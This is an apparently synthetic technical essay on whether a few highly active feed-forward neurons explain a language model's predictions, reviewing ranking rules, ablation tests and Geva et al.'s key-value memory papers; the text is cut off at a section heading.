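# Can a few highly active feed-forward neurons explain what a language model predicts?

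## Feed-forward neurons, and what it takes for one to explain a prediction

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next in a text. Almost all such models are transformers, which pass the text through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which carries information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward part, which works on each position separately. The feed-forward part (many papers call it the MLP, for multilayer perceptron) contains thousands of hidden units called feed-forward neurons, or simply neurons. Each neuron computes a single number, its activation. Feed-forward layers hold about two-thirds of a transformer's parameters, according to *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020).

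Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta that much of this research uses, has 14,336 feed-forward neurons in each of its 32 layers, or roughly 459,000 in total. On a given prompt, some neurons activate much more strongly than others, and researchers often explain a prediction by describing what each of these few responds to. Determining whether these neurons produce the prediction or are merely active at the same time requires separate calculations and experiments.

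### From the text to a score for each token

At every token position, a transformer maintains a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers, that starts out as a representation of the token itself. Each layer adds its attention output and its feed-forward output to this vector (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*). The running sum is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model normalises the sum and multiplies it by the output embedding matrix, which holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary. This gives each vocabulary token a score, called its logit. To turn the logits into probabilities, the model exponentiates them and divides each result by the sum of the exponentials.

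Often only two tokens matter, the right one and its closest rival. The margin is the right token's logit minus the rival's, and a margin of m makes the right token e^m times as probable as the rival. If the margin is zero, the two are equally probable, and if it is negative, the rival is more probable.

Because the stream is a sum, each term contributes a fixed share of the final logit through its direct route to the output. A term can also affect the logit indirectly, because later layers take the stream as their input. If an experimenter deletes a term in layer 5, the outputs of layers 6 to 32 change as well. A neuron may therefore have almost no direct effect on the margin but a large effect through later layers.

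### A feed-forward layer as a sum over neurons

Geva and colleagues write the layer, leaving out constant bias terms, as

FF(x) = f(x · Kᵀ) · V

Here x is the normalised residual stream at one position, K and V are weight matrices with one row per neuron, and f is a simple nonlinear function such as ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Write kᵢ for row i of K and vᵢ for row i of V. The same formula then becomes a sum:

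FF(x) = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ, with aᵢ = f(x · kᵢ)

Neuron i has an activation aᵢ, an input vector kᵢ and an output vector vᵢ. The more closely x aligns with kᵢ, the higher the activation. Because vᵢ is fixed after training, the neuron adds the same vector to the residual stream on every prompt, scaled by aᵢ. Geva and colleagues call kᵢ a key and vᵢ a value because they interpret a neuron as pairing a pattern in the text with a prediction of the next word. The model they studied is small by current standards, with 4,096 neurons in each of 16 layers.

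The formula also gives a neuron's direct effect on the margin. If u is the output embedding of the right token and w is that of its rival, neuron i contributes aᵢ × (vᵢ · (u − w)) to the margin, ignoring the final normalisation. The first factor is the neuron's activation. The second is how far, and in which direction, one unit of activation moves the margin, which can't be determined from the activation.

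### Gated layers, and the sign of an activation

Most current models use a different feed-forward layer. SwiGLU, the commonest version, appears in the PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen families, as *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) notes, and Google's Gemma models use a close relative. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, set out the formula for one neuron. It has a gate vector g as well as an input vector k, and its activation is a product:

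a = Swish(x · g) × (x · k), with Swish(z) = z × σ(z)

The function σ is the logistic curve, which rises from 0 to 1. Swish is therefore close to z when z is large and positive, close to zero when z is large and negative, and slightly below zero when z is moderately negative. The neuron still adds its output vector, multiplied by a, to the residual stream.

SwiGLU activations are often negative, unlike ReLU activations, which never are. When x lines up with the gate vector and points away from the input vector, the activation is strongly negative, and the neuron subtracts its output vector instead of adding it. A weakly negative gate value also flips the sign, but the resulting activation is small. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes the token "John" both when the answer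 is John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is the evangelist John. The neuron's activations are negative in these cases, so it promotes the token by subtracting its output vector.

"Most active" can therefore mean having either the largest positive activation or the largest magnitude. There is a good argument for using magnitude. Gerstner and Schütze point out that reversing the signs of both the input vector and the output vector leaves the neuron's behaviour unchanged. But the reversal makes every positive activation negative, so two models could compute the same function and yield quite different lists of "largest activations" if the lists include only positive values. Some researchers separate positive and negative activations because a neuron may do a different job in each case. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, found that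 neurons have most of their downstream influence at the two extremes, above the 97th percentile of their activations and below the 3rd.

### Two meanings of "top-activating"

Papers use "top-activating" for both the most active neurons on a prompt and a neuron's top examples. The most active neurons are those with the largest activations on one prompt, and people cite them when they explain a particular prediction. A neuron's top examples are the texts on which it reaches its highest activations, and people usually use them to describe what the neuron responds to. In a table of activations with one row for each token position in a large corpus and one column for each neuron, reading along a row gives the most active neurons, and reading down a column gives a neuron's top examples.

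A neuron's rank among all neurons on a prompt may not match how its activation there compares with its activation on other texts. A neuron that is highly active on nearly every text will often rank near the top, though its top examples may have nothing to do with the prompt. Another may be at its own maximum and still rank low, because its values are small on every text. If we pick the most active neurons on a prompt and then label them from their top examples, we are assuming that each neuron does the same thing on the prompt as on the texts that activate it most, and we need to test that assumption separately.

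### Ways to rank neurons

The simplest rule ranks neurons by the size of their activation, but that size depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. Doubling a gated neuron's input vector and halving its output vector leaves the layer's computation unchanged but doubles the neuron's activations. Multiplying the activation by the length of the output vector removes this ambiguity. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) adopts this correction because a raw activation understates the contribution of a neuron with a long output vector. A third rule standardises each neuron's activation against its own past activations, which brings out neurons that are more active than usual.

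All three rules ignore where the output vector points. A long vector that raises both candidate tokens equally leaves the margin where it was.

A gradient brings the output in. It is the rate at which some chosen quantity, such as the log-probability of the predicted token, changes as the neuron's activation changes, and one backward pass through the network yields it for every neuron at once. On its own a gradient measures how much the neuron could matter per unit, even when its activation is close to zero. Multiplying the two gives the commonest attribution score. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, define it as the size of

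a × ∂ log p(ŷ) / ∂a

where ŷ is the model's most probable next token. The product approximates what would happen if the activation fell to zero, on the assumption that the slope stays the same all the way down. In a deep network it seldom does quite that. Integrated gradients, a refinement, averages the slope at several points between a baseline and the actual activation, which in the setup of Arora and colleagues took ten backward passes. They prefer a method named RelP, which needs one pass and replaces the nonlinear steps with linear approximations for the purpose of scoring.

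A gradient score also depends on which quantity is differentiated, such as the log-probability of the model's top token, the log-probability of the actual next token, or the margin between the top two tokens. Shilov and colleagues tried all three, and each did better than ranking neurons by activation alone.

### A worked example

Suppose only three neurons affect the margin between the right token and its rival. Neuron A has an activation of 8, and each unit of activation moves the margin by 0.1. Neuron B has an activation of 3 and moves the margin by 1.0 per unit. Neuron C has an activation of 1 and moves it by −2.0 per unit.

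| Neuron | Activation | Effect per unit | Contribution | Margin without it | Margin with it alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| B | 3 | 1.0 | 3.0 | −1.2 | 3.0 |
| C | 1 | −2.0 | −2.0 | 3.8 | −2.0 |

The contributions add up to a margin of 1.8, which gives the right token a probability of about 86 percent. Removing A, the most active neuron, lowers the margin to 1.0, and the right token still wins with a probability of 73 percent. Removing B lowers the margin to −1.2, so the rival wins. Removing C raises the right token's probability, because C's contribution was negative.

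Ranking the neurons by activation gives A, B, C, and ranking them by gradient gives C, B, A. Ranking them by the size of activation times gradient gives B, C, A, which matches the true contributions exactly because the example is linear. An explanation that named only the most active neuron would therefore name A, which contributes least.

### Testing for a causal role

Even the best ranking rule yields only a list of candidates. To find out whether a neuron affects the output, an experimenter has to intervene by overwriting its activation as the model runs and seeing what changes. The usual intervention is ablation, and Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish several kinds. Zero ablation sets the activation to zero, mean ablation sets it to its average over a set of inputs, and resample ablation replaces it with its value on a randomly drawn input. Their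 own method, optimal ablation, searches for the constant that harms the model's performance least.

Zero and mean ablation remove different parts of a component's output, which is the sum of its average over a reference set and its deviation from that average on the current prompt. Zero ablation removes both parts, as *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains for attention heads, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. Suppose neuron A has an average activation of 7.9. Setting it to zero lowers the margin by 0.8, but setting it to its mean lowers the margin by only 0.01, because the neuron does almost the same thing on this prompt as it does everywhere else. Mean ablation is thus the better test of what is special about a prompt, provided that the reference set is well chosen. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) makes the same point about language tasks, where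 averaging over similar sentences leaves generic grammar processing in place and deletes only what varies between them.

With an ablation method in hand, necessity and sufficiency become measurable. Shilov and colleagues compare probability distributions over the next token by KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions agree and grows as they separate. Let p be the model's normal distribution, C a group of neurons and S a set of layers. They compute three quantities:

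- necessity: the divergence from p after zeroing the members of C that lie in S;
- sufficiency: the divergence from p after zeroing every neuron in S except C;
- layer necessity: the divergence from p after zeroing all the neurons in S.

A few neurons that score highly on a large share of prompts stay switched on in the last two tests. A group passes if both necessity figures are at least 0.7 and the sufficiency figure is at most 0.2.

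The third quantity guards against reading too much into sufficiency when the whole layer has little effect, as in the three-neuron example. Keeping only neuron A gives a divergence of about 0.08 (counting just the two tokens), well within the limit for sufficiency. But zeroing all three neurons gives a divergence of only 0.28. By the 0.7 standard the layer hardly mattered, so one neuron can easily replace it. Neuron B alone also meets the sufficiency limit, and unlike A it is necessary, because removing it gives a divergence of 0.88.

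Sufficiency in this sense means only that a group of neurons can replace the other neurons in the tested layers, because the other layers and all of the attention parts run as usual.

Arora and colleagues use a related pair of measures. Faithfulness is the share of the normal margin that remains when everything outside a chosen set is mean-ablated, and completeness is the share that remains when the set itself is mean-ablated. Both scores count the margin with every component ablated as 0, so a perfect set has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. If ablated values were set to zero instead of their means, neuron B alone would have a faithfulness of 3.0 / 1.8, or about 1.67. The model would still give the right answer, but with too much confidence, because its computation would no longer include C, which pushes the other way.

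A group of neurons can also be necessary when no single member is. Suppose three neurons each add 1.5 to the margin and the rest of the model contributes −1.0, for a margin of 3.5. Removing one of the three leaves 2.0, removing two leaves 0.5, and removing all three leaves −1.0, which flips the answer. Shilov and colleagues also found this pattern in a real model. An experimenter who ablated the neurons one at a time would wrongly conclude that none of them mattered.

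Amplification instead multiplies an activation to see whether the output moves as expected. It is good evidence that a neuron can push the output in some direction, but weak evidence that it normally does. Multiplying neuron A's activation by 15 raises the margin to 13, though A is the least important of the three neurons at its normal activation. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) mentions earlier experiments that multiplied feature values by up to 15.

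### Why an intervention can mislead

All of these tests assume that the altered state is one the model could plausibly be in. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that nothing in training makes zero a neutral value. If a neuron's activation is usually around 8, setting it to 0 gives the later layers as unusual an input as setting it to 16.

Li and Janson distinguish two ways in which ablation does damage. In deletion, the later layers lose information they needed. In what they call spoofing, the replacement value carries information of its own, so the later layers either compute as they would for a different text or receive a combination of signals that never occurred in training and produce something incoherent. Only the damage from deletion measures what the component was contributing. To see how much of the damage is spoofing, Li and Janson ablated attention heads and whole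 feed-forward blocks in GPT-2-small, an early OpenAI model, on sentences where it has to supply the right one of two names. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1 percent as much harm as zero ablation and 33.0 percent as much as mean ablation, so most of the component's apparent importance under zero or mean ablation came from the choice of replacement value. These components are much bigger than a neuron, so the percentages may not hold for neurons, but the reasoning does. Mean ablation can also do more damage than zero ablation, as *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) reports for small image classifiers, where the difference was significant.

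Using realistic values does not remove the problem, as Grant and colleagues show with a short geometrical proof. If a model's natural states fill a disc of radius r centred on the origin, they include (r, 0) and (0, r). Copying the first coordinate of (r, 0) into (0, r) gives (r, r), which is about 1.41r from the centre and so outside the disc, even though each coordinate occurs in a natural state. The same holds for nearly any shape, so an experimenter who swaps individual neurons will eventually produce a state that the model never enters by itself.

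Some of these excursions are harmless, because the later computation does not depend on the direction in which the state has moved. Grant and colleagues call others pernicious, because the altered state activates a pathway that is dormant on real text. If that pathway happens to produce the output the experimenter predicted, the hypothesis looks confirmed by a mechanism the model never uses. According to *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), this is hard to catch in practice because nobody knows beforehand which interventions on a real network succeed for the right reason.

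Ablation can also make an important neuron look dispensable, because later layers sometimes compensate for a removed component. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) takes its name from this self-repair. A single ablation figure is therefore best treated as provisional. A result is much stronger evidence if it holds under both zero and mean ablation, and under both removal and retention.

### Neurons with several roles

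Even a neuron with a solid causal effect may be hard to describe if it is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several seemingly unrelated things. The best-known example, from an image model, responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading hypothesis about why such neurons exist is superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over many neurons, so that each neuron helps represent many features.

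If that is right, the neuron is the wrong unit to study, and for several years much of the field turned to sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network trained to re-express a model's activations as a much larger set of features, few of them active at a time, and then to rebuild the original activations from those features. The rebuilding is imperfect, so an explanation in terms of SAE features describes an approximation of the model. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay, Cammarata disputed the diagnosis behind this shift, arguing that ordinary flaws in network design and weak tools had produced the classic examples, and that most neurons in modern language models have one main function.

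### What an explanation has to deliver

For neurons to explain a prediction mechanistically, they must have a causal effect on it. Changing them must change the output in the way the explanation implies, and by more than changing a random group of the same size would.

The neurons must also have a readable role, which includes both what activates a neuron and what it then adds. A description can easily miss one of these. An automated description of when Shone and Dunlap's "John" neuron fires doesn't mention John, though the neuron contributes that name in both cases. The description of a role should also be specific enough to be proved wrong. Tigges and colleagues ask that a short description predict when a neuron will fire and how strongly, which is a fair standard.

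Finally, the explanation has to hold on prompts that weren't used to find it. A search through hundreds of thousands of neurons will always turn up a few that fit a handful of sentences, which is why Shilov and colleagues searched for their groups on ten million prompts and tested them on ten million others. The range of prompts an explanation should cover depends on its purpose. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) returns to the field's founding aim of anticipating unexpected and harmful behaviour, and for that purpose success on ordinary web text is not enough. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn that standard methods, including causal analyses, can produce plausible explanations even of randomly initialised networks, which have learned nothing. An explanation by neurons therefore also has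 to do better on the trained model than the same procedure does on an untrained one.

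## Geva et al. 2021: neurons as pattern detectors paired with next-word guesses

Much of the research that interprets single neurons goes back to *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (released in 2020 but usually cited as 2021). Geva and colleagues proposed that a neuron's input vector detects a pattern in the text and its output vector encodes the words likely to follow. They tested each half of this proposal separately, then measured how the neurons in a layer combine on ordinary text. This last set of measurements bears most directly on whether a few neurons can explain a prediction.

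### A layer as a memory

The name comes from an earlier kind of network with an explicit memory. Sukhbaatar, Szlam and colleagues (2015), in *End-To-End Memory Networks*, gave a network a short story about, say, who walked into which room, followed by a question. The network turns the question into a vector u and each sentence of the story into two vectors, mᵢ for matching and cᵢ for reading out. It then computes

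pᵢ = softmax(u · mᵢ) and o = p₁c₁ + p₂c₂ + … + pₙcₙ

The softmax turns the match scores into positive weights that add up to 1, so the sentence that best matches the question contributes most to the result o. The network adds o to u and can repeat the lookup with the sum before producing an answer.

If the matching vectors are the rows of a matrix K, the read-out vectors are the rows of a matrix V, and the query is x, then one lookup is softmax(x · Kᵀ) · V. The feed-forward formula, f(x · Kᵀ) · V, differs only in the nonlinear function. Sukhbaatar, Grave and colleagues had already noticed this similarity in *Augmenting Self-attention with Persistent Memory* (2019). They then built transformers without feed-forward layers by moving the fixed vectors into the attention part, and the models performed as well as before. According to *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022), the transformer's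 inventors had pointed out the resemblance even earlier.

Unlike the 2015 network, which loads new sentences into its memory for each story, a feed-forward layer keeps the same K and V after training. The two also differ in how they weight their memories. Raising one softmax weight lowers the others, whereas any number of ReLU neurons can be strongly active at once, and their output vectors add up.

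The algebra holds for any weights, including random ones, so it is not evidence that a trained layer stores anything readable. Geva and colleagues therefore investigated empirically what the memory contains. They illustrate what they expected to find with a neuron whose input vector responds to phrases about a period of time that end in "a", and whose output vector puts most of its probability on "while".

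### What activates a neuron

The experiments use the language model from *Adaptive Input Representations for Neural Language Modeling* (Baevski and Auli, 2018). It has 247 million parameters and 16 layers, which contain 65,536 ReLU neurons in total. Its training text, WikiText-103, contains over 100 million tokens from Wikipedia, and the model's vocabulary has about 270,000 whole words. The model reached a perplexity of 18.7, which means its predictions were on average about as uncertain as a choice among 19 equally likely words.

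Geva and colleagues picked 10 random neurons from each layer, 160 in total, and computed each one's activation on every prefix of every sentence in the training text. ("I love dogs" has three prefixes: "I", "I love" and "I love dogs".) They gave each neuron's 25 highest-activation prefixes to a graduate student in natural language processing. The student looked for patterns that recurred in at least three of the 25, described them, and classified each as shallow, such as a repeated phrase, or semantic, such as a shared topic. Each neuron had only one annotator, so we don't know how much two annotators would have agreed.

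The students found at least one pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average. Between 65 and 80 percent of the prefixes fitted at least one pattern. Shallow patterns dominated in layers 1 to 9, and semantic ones were more common in layers 10 to 16. For example, the prefixes that most activated one neuron in layer 1 ended in "substitutes". A neuron in layer 6 combined a word with a topic, responding to military texts that ended in "base" or "bases". One in layer 16 responded to texts about television shows that shared no obvious wording.

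The paper prints the full annotation for neuron 895 in layer 5. Of the neuron's 25 prefixes, 21 end in the word "press", in senses that include pressing a button, a wrestling move and the news media. The student recorded a second pattern, "Press/news related", for four prefixes, three of which also end in "press". Three prefixes fit no pattern. Two of those end in "switched", but a pattern needed at least three prefixes. Some labels are debatable. For example, the student marked "Groening told the press" as news-related but not "At the post-match press".

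Three occurrences in 25 is a low threshold. Suppose 5 percent of all sentences have some property, such as mentioning a sport. That property will appear three or more times in about 13 percent of random sets of 25 sentences. But an annotator can notice any property, and with 20 unrelated properties that common, at least one will reach the threshold in about 93 percent of random sets. Finding some pattern for every neuron is therefore weaker evidence than it may seem. The coverage figure is much harder to get by chance, because it means that about 16 to 20 of the 25 prefixes shared a pattern with others. Chance also plainly doesn't explain 21 endings in "press".

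Another possible explanation, besides chance, is that texts far along any direction in a model's internal space may resemble one another even if the model doesn't use that direction. To rule this out, Geva and colleagues would have had to repeat the annotation with random vectors in place of the input vectors, and they didn't. This worry is serious because Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found patterns about as often for random directions as for single coordinates of another model's final layer.

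Geva and colleagues also ran a test that did not depend on annotators. They took 100 neurons from each layer, 1,600 in total, and removed the first token, the last token or a random token from each neuron's top 50 examples. Removing the last token changed the activation more than removing the first, though less so in the upper layers. A large effect in the lower layers is unsurprising, because the residual stream at each position starts out as a representation of the token there, and cutting the last token means reading the activation one position earlier. The smaller effect in the upper layers supports the claim that neurons there respond to more than the latest word. This is the paper's only intervention, and because it changes the text rather than the neurons, it gives causal evidence about what activates a neuron but not about how the neuron affects the output.

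Haider, Farooq and colleagues (2024), in *Looking into Black Box Code Language Models*, applied Geva et al.'s method to two models of 2.7 billion parameters that write computer code. They saw the same shift with depth, from keywords such as "assert" to themes such as image processing or loss functions, but some neurons' top examples had no common theme. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, used a stricter definition on Meta's OPT models. They counted a neuron as a token detector only if between one and five tokens accounted for at least 95 percent of its activations. The largest model, with 66 billion parameters, had 5,351 such neurons, most of them tied to variants of a single word. This is better evidence that some neurons are pattern detectors, because the definition covers nearly everything that activates a neuron rather than only its top 25 texts.

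Voita and colleagues also found neurons that don't fit this account. Some respond to a token's position in the text, whatever the words are. In some layers of the largest model, more than 70 percent of the neurons never activated across more than 20 million tokens. In layer 13 of Google's Gemma-2-2B, an annotator working with Ye and colleagues saw no clear pattern in the top ten texts for 36 of 50 randomly chosen neurons. Geva and colleagues reported a pattern for every neuron. The difference is partly because Ye's annotator had fewer texts for each neuron and had to judge the neuron as a whole. Still, Geva and colleagues' result depends on the model and on what counts as a pattern.

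### Whether the output vector matches

To study the other half of the proposal, Geva and colleagues used vocabulary projection. They multiplied each neuron's output vector by the output embedding matrix to score every word in the vocabulary, and took the highest-scoring word. This top word is the same on every prompt because the activation only scales the output vector. They then checked whether the top word matched the word that follows the neuron's highest-ranking example in the training text.

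In layers 1 to 10 the two words almost never matched. From layer 11 agreement rose quickly, reaching 3.5 percent, or about 143 of a layer's 4,096 neurons. A word drawn at random from the vocabulary would match 0.0004 percent of the time. The word that came next also tended to rank higher in the projection in later layers, even where it wasn't ranked first.

Comparing 3.5 percent with 0.0004 percent makes the result look stronger than it is, because words aren't equally common. "The" makes up roughly one word in twenty of English prose, so an output vector whose top word was "the" would match the continuation of a random text about 5 percent of the time. A fairer baseline would be how often each neuron's top word matches the continuation of another neuron's top example, which would preserve the word frequencies and break only the pairing. Without such a baseline, we can't tell how much of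 the 3.5 percent comes from frequent words.

Some of the pairings are too specific to be explained this way. The output vector of one neuron in layer 15 ranks "part" highest, and "part" comes next in 46 of the neuron's top 50 examples, in phrases such as "owing in large part". For a neuron in layer 16, the top word is "line", which comes next in 42 of the top 50, as in "ship of the line".

Such neurons are rare, however. Geva and colleagues picked the 100 output vectors whose projections put the most probability on a single word, 97 of them from layers 11 to 16, and looked at 50 top examples for each. Although these neurons had the clearest projections in the model, only 46 had at least one example that continued with the projected word. Some of those 46 matched rarely, such as the neurons for "jail" and "extratropical", which each matched in 2 of 50 examples.

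The near-zero agreement in the lower layers is hard to interpret because projection assumes that every layer represents words the same way the final layer does. Geva and colleagues call this assumption naive. A neuron in layer 3 could strongly affect the prediction through later layers even if its projection looks like noise.

Looking only at a neuron's top word can also miss the words it suppresses. Voita and colleagues examined the lowest-scoring words in the projection as well as the highest, and found that over 80 percent of their token detectors have output vectors that point away from the tokens that activate them. For instance, a neuron that detects "weather" raises the scores of "patterns" and "conditions" and lowers the score of "weather". These neurons therefore help remove the current word from the residual stream as well as suggest the next one.

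Even perfect agreement would not answer the main question, because the comparison uses the word that came next in the training text, not the model's prediction. It also doesn't test whether removing the neuron would change that prediction.

### How neurons combine within a layer

For their third set of measurements, Geva and colleagues took 4,000 random prefixes from text the model had not trained on and first counted the neurons with activations above zero. On a typical prefix, between 10 and 50 percent of a layer's neurons were active, or roughly 410 to 2,050. The number dropped towards layer 10, where semantic patterns begin to outnumber shallow ones. Even at 10 percent per layer, about 6,500 neurons across the 16 layers would be active for one prediction.

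They then projected the layer's whole output onto the vocabulary, took its top word, and compared it with the top word of every neuron in the layer. In every layer, for at least about 68 percent of the prefixes, no neuron had the same top word as the layer. As the paper states the condition, it covers all 4,096 neurons, active or not, which makes the figure more striking. (Each layer also adds a fixed bias vector, which could account for some of the mismatches.)

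A sum can easily have a top word that none of its parts has. Take a layer with two active neurons, D and E, and three candidate words:

| | "tea" | "coffee" | "beans" |
|---|---|---|---|
| D's contribution | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| E's contribution | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Layer's output | 3 | 4 | 3 |

The layer's top word is "coffee" because both neurons raise it. D's top word is "tea" and E's is "beans", so someone who knew only those top words would not expect "coffee". Both neurons are necessary, since the layer's top word would be "beans" without D and "tea" without E.

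For the remaining prefixes, at most about 32 percent, at least one neuron agreed with the layer. Geva and colleagues found that 60 percent of these cases involved a stop word (a very common word such as "the" or "of"), and that in 43 percent the prefix was shorter than five tokens. They suggest that single neurons may store very common patterns directly, so the layer doesn't need to combine several neurons. The agreement could also be a coincidence. With 4,096 neurons, at least one is likely to have "the" as its top word, and it will agree with the layer whenever the layer favours "the", even if its activation is zero. Only an ablation could show that the agreeing neuron was responsible.

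The 68 percent figure rules out the simple explanation that the layer's top word is just the top word of its most influential neuron. A small group of neurons could still explain the layer's top word. The example above needs only two, and five neurons might determine the top word even in a layer with 1,000 active ones. Geva and colleagues didn't measure how much of a layer's output comes from its most active neurons.

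Ye and colleagues later did something similar in larger models, keeping only the 10 neurons with the largest activations at each position. In the middle of Gemma-2-2B, which has 9,216 neurons per layer, those 10 accounted for 16 percent of the variance in the layer's output. In the middle of Llama-3.1-8B, they accounted for 24 percent. These are large shares for so few neurons, but most of the variance comes from the rest. Variance is also only a rough guide to the margin between the most likely next words.

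### From layer to layer

A feed-forward layer adds its output to a residual stream that already makes some words more likely than others. Geva and colleagues projected the stream onto the vocabulary just before each feed-forward layer and compared its top word with the model's final prediction. For about a third of the prefixes, the two already matched in the bottom few layers. The share of matches grew rapidly from layer 10, as did the probability that the stream gave to the final word. They conclude that most of the model's hard decisions occur before the last layer. Haider and colleagues found a similar rise in their code models, where early layers often sufficed for short contexts but longer contexts needed later layers.

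Geva et al. next compared the top-scoring word before and after a feed-forward layer. In the vast majority of cases it stayed the same, usually even though the layer's own top word was different. When it did change, it rarely changed to the layer's top word. More often it changed to a third word that neither the stream nor the layer had ranked first. For example, suppose the stream gives "later" a score of 5, "earlier" 4.5 and "again" 3, and the layer adds 2 to "again" and 1 to "earlier". "Earlier" then has the highest score, 5.5, although the layer added more to "again".

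Geva and colleagues also read 100 cases in which the last layer produced such a compromise. In 66, the new word was far in meaning from the old one, as when "people" changed to "same". In the other 34, the two words were related, as when "gastric" changed to "stomach". They conjectured that feed-forward layers might work by suppressing the leading word so that another can replace it. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, later found that these layers work mainly by promoting words instead.

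A neuron's effect on the prediction depends as much on the state of the stream as on the neuron. An activation that adds 1 to the score of "earlier" makes it the leading word if it was half a point behind, but leaves the leading word unchanged if it was three points behind. The neuron's activation and output vector are the same in both cases, so a description of the neuron alone can't distinguish them. The stream also contains everything the attention layers have added, and the projections don't separate that from what earlier feed-forward layers added.

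### From single memories to groups of neurons

Geva and colleagues never ablated a neuron, so their evidence about the output is correlational. They annotated a random sample of neurons and reported agreement figures across all neurons, but never picked out the most active ones on a prompt. In discussing related work, they distinguish their study from methods that explain individual predictions, because they aimed to understand transformers in general. Using the paper to justify explaining one output by its few most active neurons therefore goes beyond what they tested.

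The ablation by Haider and colleagues partly fills this gap. They silenced every neuron that had a chosen programming library among its top 50 examples, then measured how often the model predicted the right token after a call to that library. Accuracy fell notably on those tokens and hardly at all on other code. But the selection rule was very loose. For NumPy, a numerical library for Python, it selected 114,020 of the model's 327,680 neurons, about a third. The experiment supports a link between top examples and function across a very large group of neurons, but it can't show that a few of them would have been enough.

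The average of 3.6 patterns per neuron is another problem for the idea that each neuron has one meaning. Some of these patterns are closely related, such as texts ending in "press" and texts about the press. But a neuron's output vector is fixed, so neuron 895 promotes the same words after "She decides not to press", where "charges" would be natural, as after "At the post-match press", where "conference" would be. This is probably unhelpful in one of the two cases, and other neurons have to compensate. If single neurons respond to several things, we should therefore expect predictions to depend on combinations of neurons.

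Later papers often describe feed-forward neurons as readable memories but leave out how the network combines them. The survey *The AI Hippocampus* (2026) presents feed-forward layers as memories in which different neurons store different information. Another survey, *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), describes the first weight matrix as detecting patterns or "knowledge keys" and the second as writing the retrieved knowledge back to the residual stream. The hypothesis that particular neurons store particular facts also grew out of this work, according to *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024). *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) stays closer to the original measurements, noting that the network combines and refines the outputs of these layers, which do not work as isolated memory slots.

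Geva's later research has moved towards groups of neurons. In *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025) assume that a single neuron helps represent several concepts. They record a layer's activations over many tokens and factor the resulting table into a few hundred recurring combinations of neurons, limiting each to a small share of the layer's neurons. The combinations for the days of the week shared a core set of neurons, while neurons specific to each day raised or lowered the finer details. Amplifying a combination while the model was writing moved the text towards the matching concept, and did so better than amplifying features from sparse autoencoders. These amplification tests don't show whether the same groups produce the model's ordinary predictions.

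## Geva et al. 2022: reading a neuron by the words it promotes

The 2021 paper compared each output vector's top word with the word that followed in the training text, and found few matches outside the upper layers. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva and colleagues instead asked whether an output vector's highest-scoring words have something in common. They also measured how a layer's strongest neurons affect the leading candidates for the next word, and overwrote some activations to change what a model writes.

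### From an output vector to a change in probability

Let x be the residual stream at one position and e the output embedding of some token. If the model stopped here, and if we leave aside the final normalisation, the token's logit would be e · x. Neuron i adds aᵢvᵢ to the stream, so the logit becomes

e · (x + aᵢvᵢ) = e · x + aᵢ(e · vᵢ)

A token's unnormalised probability is the exponential of its logit, and the exponential of a sum is a product:

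exp(e · x + aᵢ(e · vᵢ)) = exp(e · x) × exp(aᵢ(e · vᵢ))

The neuron therefore multiplies each token's unnormalised probability by exp(aᵢ(e · vᵢ)). The dot product e · vᵢ is fixed after training and gives each token in the vocabulary a score. The activation aᵢ is the same for every token, so it scales the differences between these scores and, if negative, reverses their order.

According to the paper, a positive aᵢ(e · vᵢ) increases the token's probability. This isn't always true, because the probabilities have to add up to 1. Take a vocabulary of three tokens:

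| | "red" | "green" | "blue" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Neuron's addition to the logit | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Multiplier | 2.72 | 7.39 | 1 |
| Probability after | 36% | 59% | 5% |

The neuron raises the logit of "red", but "red" becomes less probable because the logit of "green" rises more. A token becomes more probable only if its multiplier is above the average multiplier, which is 3.78 here when weighted by the old probabilities. We therefore learn little from a neuron's contribution to one token until we compare it with its contributions to the others.

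### What the top words have in common

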